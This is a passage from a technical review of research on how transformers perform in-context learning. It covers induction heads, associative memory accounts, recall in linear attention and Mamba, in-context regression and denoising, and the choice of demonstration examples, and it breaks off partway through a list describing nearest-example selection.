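In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) still called the match in timing an "interesting coincidence" and noted how little was known about how the heads emerge. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a partial answer. It studies a transformer so simple that 19 numbers describe its training, on a task where the prompt pairs items with labels. Three of the numbers grew large, and together they make up an induction head, with each label first attending to the item before it. When training could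 change only those three numbers, it went almost the same way, if anything slightly faster. In this model, at least, the induction head causes the drop in loss on its own.

The circuit can also combine information from many earlier items instead of retrieving just one. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes models trained on sequences in which each token has several possible successors, whose probabilities the model has to estimate from the context. The models first gave every token equal probability, then learned to predict the tokens that had been common so far, and then abruptly switched to predicting from what had followed the current token earlier. The final head averages over all the earlier occurrences, as in kernel regression. Learning to predict common tokens seems to have delayed this last stage.

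### Weights as sums of pairs

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, built a task that needs both lookup in the context and recall from the weights. In their sequences of characters, how often one character follows another usually matches Shakespeare. These frequencies are the same in every sequence, so a model can store them in its weights. The exceptions are a few trigger characters. Within a sequence, the same randomly chosen character always follows a given trigger, but the choice changes from one sequence to the next, so the model has to find that character in the context rather than in its weights.

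When a trigger had already appeared once in the sequence, a two-layer transformer was right more than 99% of the time if the triggers were the same characters throughout training, and 95% of the time if they varied. A one-layer transformer was right about 55% of the time.

To see how the network does it, Bietti and colleagues treat its weight matrices as associative memories of the outer-product kind:

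$$
W=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j u_i^{\top},\qquad v_j^{\top}Wu_i\approx\alpha_{ij}
$$

Each term stores a link of strength $\alpha_{ij}$ from an input vector $u_i$ to an output vector $v_j$. The links hardly interfere if the vectors are nearly perpendicular, as random vectors with many entries are. The vectors in the main experiments have 128 entries, so the dot product of two different ones is typically about 0.09, compared with 1 for a vector with itself.

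Bietti and colleagues show that four such matrices can solve the task:

| Matrix | Pairs it stores | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer keys | Each position with the one before it | Finds the predecessor |
| Second-layer keys | Each trigger with its own mark | Finds the token that followed the trigger |
| Second-layer output | Each token's value with the same token as a prediction | Copies |
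| Feed-forward layer | Each token with its usual successors | Recalls global pairs |

They then trained a simplified network, with many of its other weights frozen at random values, and checked how many of these pairs each matrix had learned. The trained network matched the construction surprisingly well, although two of the matrices matched it less closely late in training.

All four matrices are associative memories, but only the last one stores anything about Shakespeare. The other three store links that are the same for every prompt, such as the link from position 12 to position 11. The pair that the model has to retrieve exists only in the context, and these stored links make it possible to look it up. Dividing the model's behavior into lookup in the context and recall from the weights tends to obscure this third role.

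The triggers used in training also limit how general the lookup can be. When the triggers were always the same characters, the second-layer keys stored only those, and the head did not respond to other repeated characters. When the triggers varied, the head responded to any character that had occurred before. The model then had to distinguish triggers from ordinary repeated characters, and it tended to rely on the copied character when that character was unlikely to come next in Shakespeare.

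The network learned the global pairs first and the induction head more slowly. Within the induction head, it learned the last step, copying, first. Before training, attention is spread almost evenly, so the head outputs a mix of all the characters so far. When a trigger appears for the second time, that mix always includes the right character, while any other character may be missing, and this is enough for the output matrix to learn to copy. Once copying works, attending to the right place lowers the loss, so the second-layer key matrix can learn, and then the first-layer one. When Bietti and colleagues froze the output matrix for the first 300 steps, the key matrices learned nothing during those steps. They also prove that in a simplified setting, one gradient step on each of the three matrices, in that order, produces the whole circuit.

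### When the context disagrees with the weights

Suppose that training has taught a model that "Smith" often follows "Mrs", and the prompt has just paired "Mrs" with "Dursley". Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, derive what a network like Bietti and colleagues' should do. If its attention is sharp, the score of a candidate $v$ after the token $q$ is approximately

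$$
\text{score}(v)\approx\log \pi(v\mid q)+c\,\frac{f(v)}{\sum_{u} f(u)}
$$

Here $\pi(v\mid q)$ is how often $v$ followed $q$ in training, $f(v)$ is how many times it has done so in the prompt, and $c$ is the strength of the induction head. The formula leaves out a small correction for prompts that begin with $q$. The first term is recall from the weights, the second is lookup in the context, and the network adds them.

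In an invented example, "Smith" follows "Mrs" 10% of the time in training and "Dursley" follows it 0.1% of the time. The natural logarithms of these frequencies are −2.3 and −6.9, so "Smith" starts 4.6 ahead. If "Dursley" follows every earlier "Mrs" in the prompt, it scores higher than "Smith" when $c$ is above 4.6. If the prompt has "Mrs Dursley" three times and "Mrs Smith" once, the lead from the context shrinks to half of $c$, and "Dursley" scores higher only if $c$ is above 9.2.

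If "Dursley" is the only word that follows "Mrs" in the prompt, the formula gives the same prediction whether "Mrs Dursley" appears once or ten times, because it uses the share of times each word follows "Mrs". This holds only if attention is perfectly sharp. If some attention goes to irrelevant tokens, each extra copy recovers a little of it.

Wang and Sato tested the idea on a two-layer model trained on pairs of capitals and countries. They gave it prompts in which one capital appeared with two different partners, neither of which it had learned in training, and varied how often each pair appeared. The model chose a partner more often as that partner became more common, and its preference switched when the two were about equally common. Sometimes it chose neither and gave an answer from its weights. It did this more when the two partners were equally common, which fits the formula, since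 neither then gets more than half of $c$. But it also did this more when one partner had nearly all the occurrences, where the formula predicts it would do so less.

Wang and Sato also found a weakness in the design used by Bietti and colleagues, which numbers positions from the start of the text. The model has to learn each link between neighboring positions separately, such as that position 11 comes before 12 and that 200 comes before 201. Wang and Sato found that such a model failed to learn most of these links beyond position 128, although it had trained on sequences of 256 tokens. If a trigger first appeared late in the text, the model could miss it. When they encoded distances between tokens instead, the model stored over 90% of the links it needed.

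### A memory model and a shortcut for values

Burns and colleagues' memory model for labelled items can do its matching in a single layer because its keys already mix each token with the one before it. These are Olsson and colleagues' mixed keys with $s$ fixed at one third, so the model has a built-in step that an ordinary transformer has to learn. With these keys and vectors of at least 50 entries, the model completed the last pair almost perfectly in sequences of up to 1,000 tokens.

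The values in this model are simply the input tokens, so whatever it retrieves is an exact copy. Burns and colleagues tried to bring some of this directness to a real transformer. Removing the value matrices altogether made training unstable, so they added a connection that passes each head's values on to a head in the next layer:

$$
V_2=W_2X+V_1
$$

In a two-layer transformer, adding the shortcut for value vectors cut the training needed to reach 95% accuracy on new pairs by about 24%. The same shortcut cut it by about 19% for query vectors and only 4% for keys. The memory model motivates the shortcut specifically for values, so it wouldn't lead us to expect nearly as large a gain for queries. The difference between values and queries wasn't statistically significant on this test, though values did better on a second test that used familiar items with new labels. An extra connection also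 gives the error signal another path through the network during training, which may explain much of the gain.

Burns and colleagues then trained language models with 8 million parameters on children's stories and tested them on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The average probability of the right name rose from about 7% to 41%, although overall loss hardly changed. The result comes from only four sentences, each in two versions, and three training runs per design.

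In models with a billion parameters, scores on two question-answering benchmarks, ARC and OpenBookQA, improved modestly, while scores on PIQA and HellaSwag barely changed. The largest and clearest gain came on a harder version of the name task, in which the model has to find the right pair of people among 25 earlier sentences. Of the tasks tested, this one most resembles looking up a pair. Burns and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at this size, and their significance test compares checkpoints from those two runs, so it can't rule out a lucky run. The shortcut appears to help models copy from the context, but these results don't show how much of in-context learning consists of copying.

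### Templates with slots

Some tasks require more than recalling a stored pair. Suppose a prompt shows the list K M N reversed to N M K, and then gives P R T. To answer T R P, the model has to apply the same reordering to new letters. An attention head that copied from the demonstration would return the demonstration's letters, and a memory of the reversed lists seen in training would return letters from those lists.

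*Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence*, by Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues, studies in-context learning in a clone-structured causal graph, which is not a transformer. The model treats a text as a path through hidden states, each of which produces one fixed token. Several states can produce the same token, so "bank" can have one state for the side of a river and another for the financial institution. After training, groups of linked states act as templates. One template might reverse lists, with a slot for each element.

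For some tasks, retrieving the right template is enough. Swaminathan and colleagues trained the model on artificial documents generated from five hidden concepts, which Xie and colleagues had designed to illustrate task inference. The model's states formed five clusters, one per concept, and a prompt activated the matching cluster. With 8 or 10 tokens of context, the model predicted the next token correctly at least 95% of the time. Here, retrieving a memory and inferring a task are the same operation. It fails when the prompt comes from a sixth concept, as expected under both views.

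Retrieval broke down when Swaminathan and colleagues trained the model on 13 operations on lists and matrices and then tested it with unfamiliar symbols. Even a complete worked example did not bring up the right template, because the template expected other symbols. The model needed a further step, which they call rebinding:

1. Find the tokens that the template predicts correctly, such as the brackets around a list, and leave them alone.
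2. Find the places where the template confidently predicts one token and the prompt has another.
3. Reassign the slots at those places to the new tokens, and leave the links between states unchanged.

In one case, the brackets alone fit three operations: reversing the list, shifting it forward and shifting it back. The model rebinds all three, but only the correct operation assigns the same symbol to a slot each time the slot comes up. Its assignments become certain while the others' stay uncertain, so the model can identify it. The same procedure works for words. After one sentence about finding life on "other terras", a version of the model trained on English used "terras" where it would otherwise have used "planets".

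Plain recall can return only what the memory contains, perhaps blended or cleaned up. Rebinding puts new contents into an old structure, producing a sequence that is in neither the weights nor the demonstrations. Labeling the foo/bar reviews may require a modest version of this, with a template for sorting text by mood and two empty slots for the labels. An induction head does something similar for single pairs, since its matching rule is fixed and the prompt supplies the contents, but it cannot represent a rule like "the third element goes first".

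Rebinding changes the table that links states to tokens. This table is one of the model's parameters, so strictly speaking rebinding isn't in-context learning. Swaminathan and colleagues conjecture that a transformer could achieve the same effect in its activations, with its weights fixed. Their results show that template retrieval and rebinding are sufficient for these tasks in one kind of model, but not whether transformers use them.

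### Models with a fixed-size memory

If in-context learning is recall, then models that are bad at recall should be bad at in-context learning. Models with a fixed-size memory are a natural group to test. A transformer keeps the key and value of every token, so its memory grows with the text. Linear attention can instead add each key-value pair to a fixed-size outer-product memory and then discard the pair. Newer versions of linear attention also erase or fade old entries. Mamba, a popular state-space model, likewise compresses the text into a fixed-size state.

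These models do have trouble with recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained four kinds of linear attention and a standard transformer, each with about 340 million parameters. When a rare pair of tokens had already occurred in the same text, so the second token could be copied, the linear models' loss on that token was 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than the transformer's. On other tokens, the losses were nearly equal.

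Lindqvist and Orvieto also looked at rare tokens that returned after at least 512 tokens. The linear models were 0.52 to 0.85 nats worse when the word before the token was the same as the first time, but only 0.02 to 0.20 nats worse when it was different. So the linear models mainly lack the exact, long-distance matching that an induction head does.

Ordinary questions can hide the transformer's advantage over linear models in using text from the prompt. On a set of trivia questions with a substituted answer planted in the accompanying document, the transformer gave the planted answer only 16.4% of the time and the best linear model 14.4%. Both used the document much more when the prompt instead ended with the exact four words that came before the answer in the document. The transformer then gave the planted answer 73.8% of the time and the linear model 60.3%.

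Linear models fail at recall mostly because ordinary training doesn't reliably teach the skill, not because their fixed state is too small. On an artificial test with random pairs, the number of pairs a linear model could recall was about one thirty-second of the number of entries in its state. By that measure, a single layer of the language models could hold thousands of pairs, and when Lindqvist and Orvieto trained one such layer directly on the test, it recalled 3,442 out of 4,096. When a linear language model had to reproduce a 4,096-token passage, having already seen the passage helped very little, but after training on copying, the model was 99.8% accurate. Only 1.7% of the tokens in normal text were rare repeated pairs, so ordinary training does little to reward recall. Repeating sentences in the training text and giving more weight to tokens that benefit from distant context closed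 the gap on distant rare pairs but made general prediction slightly worse.

*Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) uses heads that return the value for the most recent key identical to the query, or nothing if no key matches. A two-layer model of this kind, trained on only eight pairs, recalled 4,096 almost perfectly, and its attention showed a clean induction circuit. As language models, however, these networks performed only as well as standard transformers with a little over half as many parameters, although they recalled rare pairs over long distances better than a fixed-state model of comparable size. Training one of the smaller models for longer improved its overall predictions but made its recall worse. Brösamle attributes part of the shortfall to an immature training method, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to exact matching, but the results show that good recall does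 not guarantee good text prediction.

*Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (2024) reports that Mamba performs about as well as transformers at in-context learning, both on simple functions learned from examples and on more complex language tasks. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024) finds that Mamba matched transformers on standard regression tasks, in which the model has to infer a numerical function from the examples in the prompt, but fell behind on tasks that required unusual kinds of retrieval. A hybrid of Mamba and attention did better than either on the tasks where each struggled.

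This dissociation is weaker evidence than it seems that in-context learning and recall are different abilities. A prompt with a dozen demonstrations is short, and Lindqvist and Orvieto's results suggest that a fixed-size state can easily hold it. Mamba could therefore be recalling the demonstrations in the tasks where it does well. Even if Mamba uses another method, a transformer might solve the same tasks by lookup.

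The result on sparse parity is harder to explain away, because Mamba did better than transformers on that task. Each input is a string of bits, and the label indicates whether an odd number of bits in a small subset are on. The subset changes from prompt to prompt. Flipping any bit in the subset reverses the label, so a demonstration that matches the query almost everywhere can easily have a different label. A model also can't learn a suitable measure of similarity in training, since the right measure is different for each prompt. To do well, it has to work out from the demonstrations which bits matter, which it can't do by retrieving the most similar one.

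## Small models on tasks that copying cannot solve

Sparse parity has only two possible answers, and both usually appear among the demonstrations. In linear regression, the right answer is a number that almost never appears in the prompt, so a model that only copies labels will get it wrong.

### Regression from examples

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) introduced the version of the task that most later work follows. Each prompt has its own hidden list of 20 random weights, $w$. Each demonstration pairs a random input $x$, also 20 numbers, with the label $y=w\cdot x$, and the query is one more random input. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on 32 million of these prompts and no text.

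Predicting a label by averaging the labels of similar examples can fail even in two dimensions. Suppose the hidden rule is $y=x_1+2x_2$, and the prompt contains (1, 0) with label 1 and (0, 1) with label 2. The query (1, 1) is equally close to both demonstrations, so an average weighted by closeness gives 1.5, however quickly the weights fall with distance. The correct answer is 3. For the query (2, −1), the correct answer is 0, which this method also cannot produce, because every weighted average of 1 and 2 lies between 1 and 2.

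Least squares instead looks for the weights that minimize the total squared error on the demonstrations. If the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $Y$ lists the labels, the solution is

$$
\hat w=(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}Y
$$

The last part, $X^{\top}Y=\sum_i y_i x_i$, is the outer-product memory again, which one step of gradient descent also produces. For the two demonstrations above it equals (1, 2), which is correct only because the two inputs are perpendicular. Adding a third demonstration, (1, 1) with label 3, changes the memory to (4, 5), which no rescaling can turn into (1, 2). Multiplying by the inverse matrix recovers (1, 2) by correcting for the overlap between the inputs.

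Garg and colleagues compared their transformer with both kinds of memory, one that averages the labels of the few nearest demonstrations and one that predicts from the average of the $y_i x_i$. Both memories did far worse than the transformer. On a scale where always guessing zero has an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 with 40. Least squares is exact from 20 demonstrations onwards.

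The transformer might still have stored some of the weight lists from training and retrieved the one that fitted best. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best of all 32 million would leave an error of about 0.2. They also trained a model on only 10,000 different lists, the best of which would leave an error of about 0.5, and it was nearly as accurate as the original.

### Which method the model resembles

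Several good methods would achieve low error, so low error alone doesn't show which one a transformer uses. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) therefore compared the transformer's predictions with those of least squares and nearest neighbors in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, using inputs of eight numbers. The average squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of least squares was below 0.01 for almost any number of demonstrations. The predictions of nearest neighbors were much further from the transformer's.

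The comparison is most informative with fewer than eight demonstrations, because infinitely many weight vectors then fit the data exactly. The conventional least-squares solution is the shortest of these vectors, and the transformer's predictions matched its predictions. The shortest vector is a sensible choice here because the training weights came from a distribution centered on zero.

With noisy labels, the best method is ridge regression, which replaces $X^{\top}X$ with $X^{\top}X+\lambda I$ and so pulls the weights toward zero. The ideal $\lambda$ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the weights. Akyürek and colleagues varied both variances, and in every case ridge regression with the ideal $\lambda$ described the transformer better than ridge regression with the other values they tried.

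A one-layer transformer most resembled a single gradient step, though not closely. Models with two to four layers most resembled ridge regression, even without noise, and those with eight or more matched least squares. So a transformer with little room to compute implements something like the outer-product memory, and deeper ones improve on it.

Akyürek and colleagues also looked for signs of this improvement inside the network. They froze a trained transformer and trained small networks, called probes, to read quantities from its activations. The memory $X^{\top}Y$ became readable at about layer 7 and the least-squares weights at about layer 12. In the example with three demonstrations, (4, 5) would become readable at an earlier layer than (1, 2). Probes recovered $X^{\top}Y$ much less well from a transformer trained with one fixed rule, which it did not have to learn from the prompt. The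 model may not use every quantity that a probe can read, but this order is what we would expect if the model first builds the memory and then corrects it. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) shows that a transformer can make such a correction, by giving an explicit construction that performs ridge regression to any desired precision.

### Retrieval with a smoother kernel?

A defender of the conjecture can reply that regression is still retrieval, only with a smoother kernel than nearest neighbors. The ridge prediction is, after all, a weighted sum of the demonstrated labels:

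$$
\hat y=\sum_i s_i\,y_i,\qquad s_i=x_i\cdot\big[(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}x\big]
$$

This even looks like attention, with the inputs as keys, the labels as values and the part in square brackets as the query vector.

The weights are strange for a memory, however, because the method can give an exact match only part of the weight and subtract part of another label. With the same three demonstrations, no noise, and the query (1, 0), which the prompt already contains with the label 1, the weights are 2/3 for that demonstration, −1/3 for (0, 1) and 1/3 for (1, 1). The sum is $\tfrac23\cdot1-\tfrac13\cdot2+\tfrac13\cdot3=1$.

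Softmax weights are never negative, but this alone doesn't refute the reply. Smart and colleagues show that a softmax head with nearly uniform attention and very large values approximates linear attention plus a multiple of the average value. Linear attention allows negative weights, so the reply can be extended from averaging to the outer-product memory.

The associative memory account can't easily explain the inverse matrix, because that matrix depends on all the inputs in the prompt. Removing one demonstration changes the weights of the others, which would not happen if each weight depended only on how closely its demonstration resembled the query. To form the right query vector, the model must first compute how the demonstrated inputs overlap, which is most of the regression.

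Garg and colleagues' tests on unusual prompts also count against a smoother kernel. In one, each of the 20 coordinates had the same sign in every demonstration, so all the demonstrations lay in one corner of the space. The query almost certainly lay in another, which made even the nearest demonstrations a poor guide. The transformer's error rose to 0.062 with 20 demonstrations and 0.004 with 40, but it stayed close to that of least squares. Doubling the length of the query or shrinking it to a sixteenth also did little harm. But tripling the size of all the inputs raised the error with 40 demonstrations to 0.58, so the transformer had learned to do regression on inputs of roughly the size it trained on.

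Decision trees are harder still for a kernel. Garg and colleagues trained another transformer on trees that check the signs of at most four of an input's 20 numbers before giving an answer. The numbers checked depend on the branch and change from prompt to prompt. The overall similarity between two inputs depends mostly on numbers that don't affect the answer. With 100 demonstrations, the transformer's error was 0.12. XGBoost, a standard method for learning trees, had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 when it received only the signs. Garg and colleagues do not identify the method the transformer learned.

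The defender is right that the prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, but this is true of every method whose predictions are linear in the labels. The conjecture holds only if the weights come from the examples' resemblance to the query, and in regression they come mainly or entirely from something else.

These transformers were trained only on regression problems, so they show what the architecture can learn, not what language models do. Behavioral tests address whether pretrained language models can also do regression.

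### Known tasks and new ones

Task inference offers another way to produce a number that isn't in the prompt: identify the rule from those seen in training, and apply it. As a formula, the averaging over tasks that Xie and colleagues propose is

$$
p(y\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\text{task}}p(y\mid\text{task},\text{query})\;p(\text{task}\mid\text{demonstrations})
$$

Xie and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the second factor shrinks exponentially for every wrong task as demonstrations accumulate. The joins between demonstrations add misleading evidence about the task, because ordinary documents seldom contain such transitions. A biography, for example, seldom jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof therefore requires each demonstration to supply enough evidence about the task to outweigh the distortion from its join. It also assumes that the right task is among those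 in the training distribution.

Regression makes the formula concrete. Suppose that training used only $M$ weight vectors $w_1,\dots,w_M$, all equally often, and that the labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The best estimate of the hidden weights is then

$$
\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j(y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big)
$$

This is a softmax average over stored vectors, much like a retrieval step in a modern Hopfield network, with the training tasks as the stored patterns and the demonstrations as the cue. So when the list of tasks is finite, inferring the task is the same calculation as recalling it from the weights.

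Suppose the list contains only the tasks (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the noise variance is 0.25. After the demonstration (1, 0) with label 1, the first task has a probability of 88%, which rises to 98% after (0, 1) with label 2. But if the prompt's real rule is (3, 3), both inputs have label 3, and the two tasks fit equally badly. The estimate is then (1.5, 1.5), so the prediction for (1, 1) is 3 when it should be 6. More demonstrations can't fix this, because the estimate always lies between the two stored tasks.

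In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on task lists of different lengths, up to about a million tasks. Each input had eight numbers, and the models saw up to 16 demonstrations. They compared each model with two ideal methods, recall from its task list and ridge regression. Ridge regression is the best method if any weights are possible and they follow a Gaussian distribution.

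With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer performed almost exactly like recall from the list, doing as well as possible on tasks from training and badly on new ones. With longer lists, it moved toward ridge regression and handled new tasks much better than recall could. More examples of the same tasks pushed the model toward recall when the list was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and toward ridge regression when it was above. Recall gives the lowest training loss at every list length, so something else about how transformers learn must favor ridge regression.

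Raventós and colleagues tested whether the model stores the tasks in blurred form, as it might if the longer lists exceed its capacity. This is the smoother kernel again, now applied to memories in the weights. They replaced each stored task with a Gaussian cloud and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred memory.

The switch also doesn't seem to result from too little training. Training a smaller model for four times as long left its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Models trained on fewer tasks than the threshold first approached ridge regression and later turned back toward recall, while models trained on more kept approaching ridge regression. The threshold roughly doubled each time the inputs doubled in length, from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32, whereas the number of stored tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially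 with input length.

Raventós and colleagues call the general method non-Bayesian, but it is non-Bayesian only relative to the list of training tasks. Ridge regression is itself task inference over a Gaussian distribution of tasks, as in Wu and colleagues' case. So the experiment rules out recall from a list as an explanation for models above the threshold, but it can't distinguish the learning algorithm view from task inference over a broader set of tasks than training contained.

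### Denoising, where a blend is the right answer

Memory retrieval does much better on a task that Smart and colleagues designed for it. Each prompt contains clean vectors $X_1,\dots,X_L$ from some distribution, followed by one more vector from the same distribution with Gaussian noise added. The model has to recover the clean version of the last vector. There are no labels, and the distribution changes from prompt to prompt. The clean vectors lie in a random flat subspace in one version, on a random sphere in another, and in a few tight clusters in the third.

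The best guess, measured by squared error, is the average of all the clean vectors that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how probable each is. If the clean vectors all have the same length and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, a candidate $x$ has a weight proportional to $\exp(x\cdot\tilde x/\sigma^2)$, where $\tilde x$ is the noisy vector. The model doesn't know the distribution, but the prompt supplies a sample from it, which suggests the estimate

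$$
\hat x=\frac{\sum_t X_t\exp(X_t\cdot\tilde x/\sigma^2)}{\sum_t\exp(X_t\cdot\tilde x/\sigma^2)}
$$

This is softmax attention, with the clean vectors as both keys and values and the noisy vector as the query. Smart and colleagues prove that it converges to the best possible answer as the prompt gets longer. The number $b$, which sets the sharpness of retrieval, should be one over the noise variance, so the layer should return nearly a single memory when there is little noise and blend many when there is a lot.

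Smart and colleagues then trained single attention layers on prompts of 500 clean vectors, each with 16 numbers. The learned matrices were close to multiples of the identity, so each layer compared and averaged the vectors almost unchanged. The equivalence between attention and memory retrieval requires such matrices, and here training produced them. The layers came close to the best possible error on subspaces and spheres. For clusters, the learned sharpness was about 5, while the idealized formula gives 10, though a broad range of settings works about equally well.

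In memory terms, the clean vectors shape an energy landscape and the noisy vector is the starting state $s$:

$$
E(s)=\frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert s\rVert^2-\frac1\beta\log\sum_t\exp(\beta\,X_t\cdot s)
$$

This is Ramsauer and colleagues' energy with an adjustable first term. $\beta$ is the layer's learned sharpness, and $\alpha$ is the factor by which the layer scales its output. One gradient step, now of size $\alpha$, again gives the layer's output exactly. Any other step size would leave some of the old state in the result, much as the residual stream does.

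A Hopfield network would normally repeat the step until the state settled, but this increases the expected error. In this example, the only possible clean vectors are the three patterns from the worked example in the theory section, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). They are equally likely, and the noise variance is 1/8, so $b=8$. If the noisy vector is (0.8, 0.6), the original was (1, 0) with a probability of 83% and (0, 1) with a probability of 17%. One step gives (0.83, 0.17), which has an expected squared error of 0.28. Repeating the step until convergence gives almost exactly (1, 0), which has an expected squared error of 0.34 because it leaves out the 17% chance that the original was (0, 1).

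More noise makes the damage worse. At $b=1$ the energy has only one minimum, so the final answer does not depend on the query. Smart and colleagues show the same failure for points on a circle, and in the subspace task repeated steps shrink the state toward zero. The formula is meant for a noisy observation, but a second step applies it to the first estimate, so it uses the context again and loses more of the query.

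This result keeps the memory's energy function but not exact recall, since the output is normally a vector that no token in the prompt contains. The memories are still in the prompt. Given a long enough prompt, a layer trained only on eight-dimensional subspaces could denoise subspaces of other dimensions with a mild loss of accuracy, so it can't have been recalling subspaces from training.

Smart and colleagues chose tasks that one attention layer could solve, though, and on the sphere and cluster tasks the ideal answer is essentially an average of items like those in the prompt. The denoising results therefore show that retrieval can be the best possible in-context computation when the task requires blending, but regression requires a different computation.

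### Recalling a sequence and continuing it

Many tasks combine lookup with calculation. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025) uses one such task to examine the two together. In each sequence of five-dimensional points, the same random rotation $U$ (sometimes with a reflection) takes each point to the next, so $x_{i+1}=Ux_i$. A handful of points is enough to determine $U$. Each prompt interleaves pieces of several sequences. A symbol at the start of each piece identifies its sequence, but the symbols change from prompt to prompt, so the model must learn from the context which symbol belongs to which sequence.

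When a symbol returns, its sequence resumes where it left off. The first point after the symbol appears nowhere in the prompt, so to predict it the model has to find the earlier piece with that symbol, take its last point and apply the right rotation. The model can predict the second point without using the symbol, because the first point normally fits only one of the earlier sequences and so shows which one has resumed.

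A transformer with 2.4 million parameters learned to predict the second point long before the first. With five sequences in the prompt, its predictions of the first point barely improved until it had trained on about 25 million examples, then improved abruptly. Even with only one sequence to recall, they didn't start improving until about 15 million examples. The delay is surprising because the symbol contains all the information needed for both predictions.

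Daniels and colleagues then altered the prompts:

| Change to the prompt | First point after the symbol | Later points |
|---|---|---|
| Use the symbol of a different earlier sequence | Wrong, once recall has emerged | Hardly affected |
| Make all the sequences reach the same point when one resumes | Right | Much worse, though the symbol identifies the sequence |
| Use a symbol that has not appeared before | No better than a guess | Right at first, but worse late in training |

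The wrong symbol misleads only the first prediction, so the later ones must rely on the points. The shared point confirms this. It temporarily makes the sequences impossible to tell apart by their points, leaving the symbol as the only clue, and the model failed to use it. With two sequences in the prompt, the error on the second point rose from about 0.01 to nearly 1. The unfamiliar symbol is an exception, since it eventually led the model to treat the resumed sequence as new.

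To see whether separate parts of the network made the two predictions, Daniels and colleagues removed as many connections as they could while preserving one prediction or the other. Out of 32,936 connections, 200 were enough to predict the first point fairly well and 40 were enough for the second. The two sets had no connections in common, and each was bad at predicting the other point. They tested only one arrangement of five sequences, on a model from an earlier training run, so the complete separation may not hold more generally. But together with the results from the altered prompts, this is good evidence for two mechanisms.

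Both mechanisms seem to include a lookup in the context. The cue is a symbol in one case and the latest point in the other, since continuing a sequence also requires matching that point to something earlier in the prompt. Both mechanisms must then apply a rotation worked out from the examples, because the lookup alone does not supply the answer. Daniels and colleagues contrast recall by symbol with a "Bayesian-style" prediction from the points, but this contrast does not neatly separate memory from learning.

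A similar gap appeared in OLMo-2 7B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. Daniels and colleagues gave it two demonstrations of English-to-Spanish translation with the uninformative labels "X:" and "Y:". Until about 50,000 training steps, it was much worse at the first token of the translation than at the second. The gap disappeared when the labels named the two languages, so the model could already begin a translation but couldn't yet infer the task from the demonstrations. This comparison is looser than the one with rotations, since the first word of a translation reveals a good deal about the second.

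### Two failures

*From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning* (Wibisono and Wang, 2024) describes two cases where a transformer's ability to learn a simple rule from demonstrations depends entirely on whether the rule appeared in training. This suggests that transformers cannot learn every simple rule from demonstrations.

In one task, every training sentence consists of blocks that repeat their first token, such as K M K, P R P, S T S. The test prompt instead contains blocks that repeat their second token, K M M and P R R, and then begins a new block with S T. The right continuation is T, but one-layer and five-layer transformers almost never produced it. Wibisono and Wang prove that a model that fits the training data perfectly will output S, no matter how many demonstrations the prompt contains. The model could have copied T from the prompt, but it failed because the demonstrations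 didn't change its rule for choosing what to copy.

In the other failure, the answer has to come from the weights. Each training sentence begins with one word of a pair and ends with the other, with four unrelated words between them. If the pairs were countries and capitals, a sentence might start with "Kenya" and end with "Nairobi". The test prompt puts the pairs side by side, as in "Kenya Nairobi Peru Lima Japan", and the trained models almost never gave the equivalent of "Tokyo". According to the theorem, the ideal model would answer "Nairobi", because the sixth word of a training sentence is always the partner of the first. It would recall a stored pair, but using the cue from training instead of the pattern in the demonstrations.

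A model much simpler than the transformer can succeed when word order is unhelpful. Continuous bag of words, which predates the transformer, adds up the vectors of the surrounding words, ignoring their order. Wibisono and Wang trained it on artificial sentences in which a capital could appear anywhere relative to its country. Given one to five demonstrations, it named the right capital 65% to 82% of the time, while a five-layer transformer never exceeded 34%. The same transformer was right 77% to 100% of the time on countries' three-letter Olympic codes, which always came directly after the country in both training and the prompt. The bag-of-words model has no attention mechanism for looking anything up, so it completes the analogy by simple recall from its weights.

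Recall from the weights and task inference both predict these two failures, because the required pattern was missing from training. The failures count against the idea that transformers fit whatever rule the demonstrations follow. But each training set contained only one kind of pattern, the extreme low end of the range that Raventós and colleagues explored. Their transformers also failed on new tasks when trained with so little variety, while those trained on tens of thousands of tasks did not.

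## Experiments that select or reorder the examples

Changing a large language model's prompt is a much easier way to test a theory than retraining the model. If the model looks up its answer in the context, the demonstrations most similar to the query should help most, and their order should make no difference. In practice, similar demonstrations usually help, but order also matters, and one good set used for every query sometimes works better than sets chosen to match each query.

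### Choosing the nearest examples

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, began with a puzzle about GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model. With four random sets of demonstrations, it judged the sentiment of sentences from film reviews correctly 94% to 96% of the time, but with a fifth set it managed only 87%. They therefore chose a new set for each query, using a procedure that is still the standard baseline:

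1. Run every labelled example in a large pool through an encoder, a separate network that turns a text into a single vector (its embedding).
2. Embed the query in the same way.
3. Rank the examples by how close their vectors are to the query's.
4. Take the top K, along with their labels.
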